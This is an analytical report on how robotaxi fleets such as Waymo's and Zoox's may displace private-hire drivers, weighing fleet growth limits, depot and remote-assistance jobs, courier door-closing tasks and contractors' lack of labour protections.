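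Unions often count everyone who could be affected. Delegates at a conference of the British union GMB heard that robotaxis put more than 300,000 private-hire drivers' jobs at risk, according to Morning Star's *More than 300,000 jobs at risk from robotaxis launching this summer* (2026). London alone has nearly 15,000 black-cab drivers and 105,000 private-hire drivers, The Irish Times reports. By Uber's ratio, replacing them all would take 30,000 robotaxis, probably more because many cab drivers work full-time. Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars across all its cities by the end of 2027. Most drivers therefore can't lose their work to robotaxis in the next year or two, though all of them may be at risk eventually.

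### How quickly fleets can grow

Waymo plans to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). It would have to double its October fleet in ten weeks and then add 1,000 cars a month. Money should be less of a problem than building the cars, fitting the sensors and finding somewhere to keep them, which are harder to speed up. Waymo recently borrowed $5 billion, and the 16,000 additional cars would cost $1.6 billion at the $100,000 each estimated earlier for its newer model.

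If Waymo succeeds, 20,000 cars making 18 rides a day would provide 360,000 daily rides, or 4% of the estimated 9 million. Waymo alone would be close to the 5% share that Goldman forecasts for 2030 two years early, although some of its rides would be new business that drivers would not have had.

Federal exemptions allow a company only 2,500 vehicles a year that don't meet standard safety requirements, such as having a steering wheel or pedals (S&P Global, 2025). The regulator granted Zoox a two-year exemption in July 2026 (Salvador, 2026, *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*). Zoox could therefore add at most 5,000 cars in that time, enough to do the work of 20,000 drivers by Uber's ratio. Waymo's cars have steering wheels, so the limit doesn't restrict them.

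BCG estimates that a company can need about two years to get permission to carry passengers without a safety driver and up to two more to arrange chargers, parking and staff, though some of this work can overlap. Starting in an American city costs $15 million to $30 million, which is $150,000 to $300,000 per car for a fleet of 100 and $15,000 to $30,000 per car for a fleet of 1,000. Operators therefore have a strong reason to enlarge their fleets in big cities before trying small ones.

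BCG also says operators typically add only 250 to 300 cars a year in each city. Waymo's plan would require about 1,200 more in each of the 13 metropolitan areas that Herger lists, within 14 months. Either Waymo will miss its target or BCG's January estimate is already out of date. Waymo's October expansion suggests the estimate is quite possibly out of date, but expanding a service area is easier than adding cars.

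Passengers' reluctance could also slow the spread of robotaxis. Only 30% to 35% of Americans and Europeans told BCG they were willing to use robotaxis, compared with about 60% of Chinese consumers. BCG warns that one serious accident could delay expansion for years.

### Depots and remote assistance

Robotaxi companies still need people to clean, charge and repair cars and to help them when they get stuck. Burleigh (2026) reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, denies that the technology is taking human work and points to jobs for technicians and operators. The industry analyst Harry Campbell told Nashville Scene that "the core purpose of automation inevitably means fewer jobs". The disagreement is about whether there are enough new jobs to replace those lost.

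In Nashville, Lyft runs depots for Waymo through its fleet company, Flexdrive. Lyft says it is creating more than 70 full-time jobs there in 2026, for technicians, managers, fleet coordinators and maintenance specialists. Current or former Lyft drivers took half the positions the company had filled for its new depot.

One former driver, Chauncy Thompson, inspects, cleans and charges the cars and checks their tyres. Landymore (2026) reports in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* that he prefers the job to driving, partly because the hours are regular. Lyft arranged the interviews, so unhappy workers were unlikely to appear. Another former driver, Jonathan Baines, became a lead in fleet operations after more than a decade of driving. He had also run operations at the department store Nordstrom, according to Lyft's profile of him, so his promotion is weak evidence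 that an ordinary driver could make the same move.

Waymo had just over 100 cars in Nashville in September. If each car replaces one and a quarter to just over two full-time jobs, the fleet would replace about 125 to 210 jobs, and the 70 new jobs would offset a third to just over half of that loss. That is more than critics usually suggest, but Lyft has probably staffed the depots for a larger fleet. If the same 70 people looked after 500 cars, their jobs would offset only about a tenth of the loss.

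Remote assistance, in which agents answer questions from the car's software but don't steer, adds fewer jobs. Waymo (2026) says in *Advice, not control* that it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 cars and over 400,000 rides a week. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 290 full-time workers, or roughly one for every ten cars. Half of those on duty were in the Philippines, according to Futurism, so American drivers couldn't take many of these jobs.

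Cars need remote help whether or not they have passengers. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's remote staff helped its cars in California 161,824 times, or about four times per 100 rides. Hubbard found that requests per mile stayed the same as in the previous quarter, even though the cars drove more miles empty. Better software could reduce the need for remote staff even as the fleet grows.

Remote assistance and a depot with 70 staff for 500 cars would together provide about 24 full-time jobs per 100 cars, compared with the 125 to 210 jobs those cars replace. This is a steeper fall than Kaplan and colleagues estimate, partly because the figure of 24 excludes customer support and staff who go out to stranded cars. The estimate is consistent with Uber's view that new roles are unlikely to absorb most of the affected drivers.

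### Couriers who close car doors

A robotaxi can't drive off if a passenger leaves a door open. Waymo and DoorDash confirmed to 404 Media that they had begun a pilot in Atlanta that alerts nearby couriers when this happens (*Waymo Is Getting DoorDashers to Close Doors on Self Driving Cars*). Fortune reports that one job paid $6.25 plus another $5. In Los Angeles, workers on Honk, an app for towing companies, have earned up to $24 for closing a door. Towing a Waymo during a power cut in San Francisco paid up to $80.

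Some workers have spent up to an hour looking for the car, which would reduce the pay for a $24 job to $24 an hour before fuel. Waymo said in 2025 that door problems were "not too common". Even if one ride in 1,000 ended with an open door, California's 51,000 daily rides would create only 51 door-closing jobs a day.

Gray and Suri argue that automation keeps creating hidden human tasks, and closing car doors is a good example. After removing the driver, the company finds that the driver also closed doors and woke sleeping passengers. Cars with self-closing doors would end one of these tasks, but new cars and new cities would probably bring others.

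Remote assistance also fits Gray and Suri's argument that human work continues. An investigation by Senator Edward J. Markey's office concluded that the public knew little about AV companies' reliance on remote workers. But Gray and Suri's argument doesn't address how much human work remains. A hundred robotaxis can need human help every day and still provide far fewer jobs than a hundred taxis.

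*A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions* (Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, 2026) describes how companies reorganise the work that is left after automation. They may divide a driver's old tasks among several jobs, combine tasks into one new or larger job, or create jobs that exist only to support the automated system. For example, a driver might clean the car, notice a worn tyre and calm a lost passenger, while a robotaxi company could give those tasks to a cleaner, a mechanic and a call-centre worker in three different places. Adding up the surviving tasks can therefore overstate the number of jobs that one displaced driver could get.

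### Why contractors bear the loss differently

An employee who loses a job to a machine is usually dismissed on a set date, with some chance of severance pay. US federal law requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. Gig workers who are contractors have none of this protection, because the platform never promised them any hours. Uber's British drivers are slightly better off, since a 2021 UK Supreme Court ruling made the company treat them as "workers" with holiday pay, but that status doesn't give them a right to redundancy pay.

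Unemployment insurance also works badly for drivers. In the United States it mainly covers employees, although Congress made a temporary exception for the self-employed during the pandemic. Extending it to drivers wouldn't solve the problem, because people who leave a job voluntarily usually can't claim. A driver who stopped logging on after a year of longer waits between trips could appear to have quit by choice.

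Drivers also have to keep paying for car loans and insurance when they get fewer trips. Suppose a driver earns $800 in a 40-hour week, spends $150 on a car loan and insurance and another $150 on fuel and wear, and keeps $500. If robotaxis reduce the driver's trips by 20%, and fuel and wear fall by the same share, the driver earns $640, still pays $150 for the loan and insurance, spends $120 on fuel and wear, and keeps $370, which is 26% less. The driver would have to work 50 hours at that slower pace to earn $800 again.

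Quartz compares these drivers with taxi owners who borrowed to buy medallions, the licences some cities require for taxis, and ended up owing more than the licences were worth when Uber arrived. A car requires a smaller loan and has other uses, so most drivers stand to lose much less. But someone who has just bought a newer car to qualify for better-paid rides could owe more than the car would sell for.

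Many drivers have other income to fall back on. In a 2015 survey cited by Truslow and Higgins, 52% of Uber's American drivers had another full-time job, and about a third had no other job. The survey is old, but it suggests that a modest average loss could still be severe for a large minority. These drivers also have to decide for themselves when the job is over, because the app doesn't show whether a bad month is due to robotaxis, new drivers or the season.
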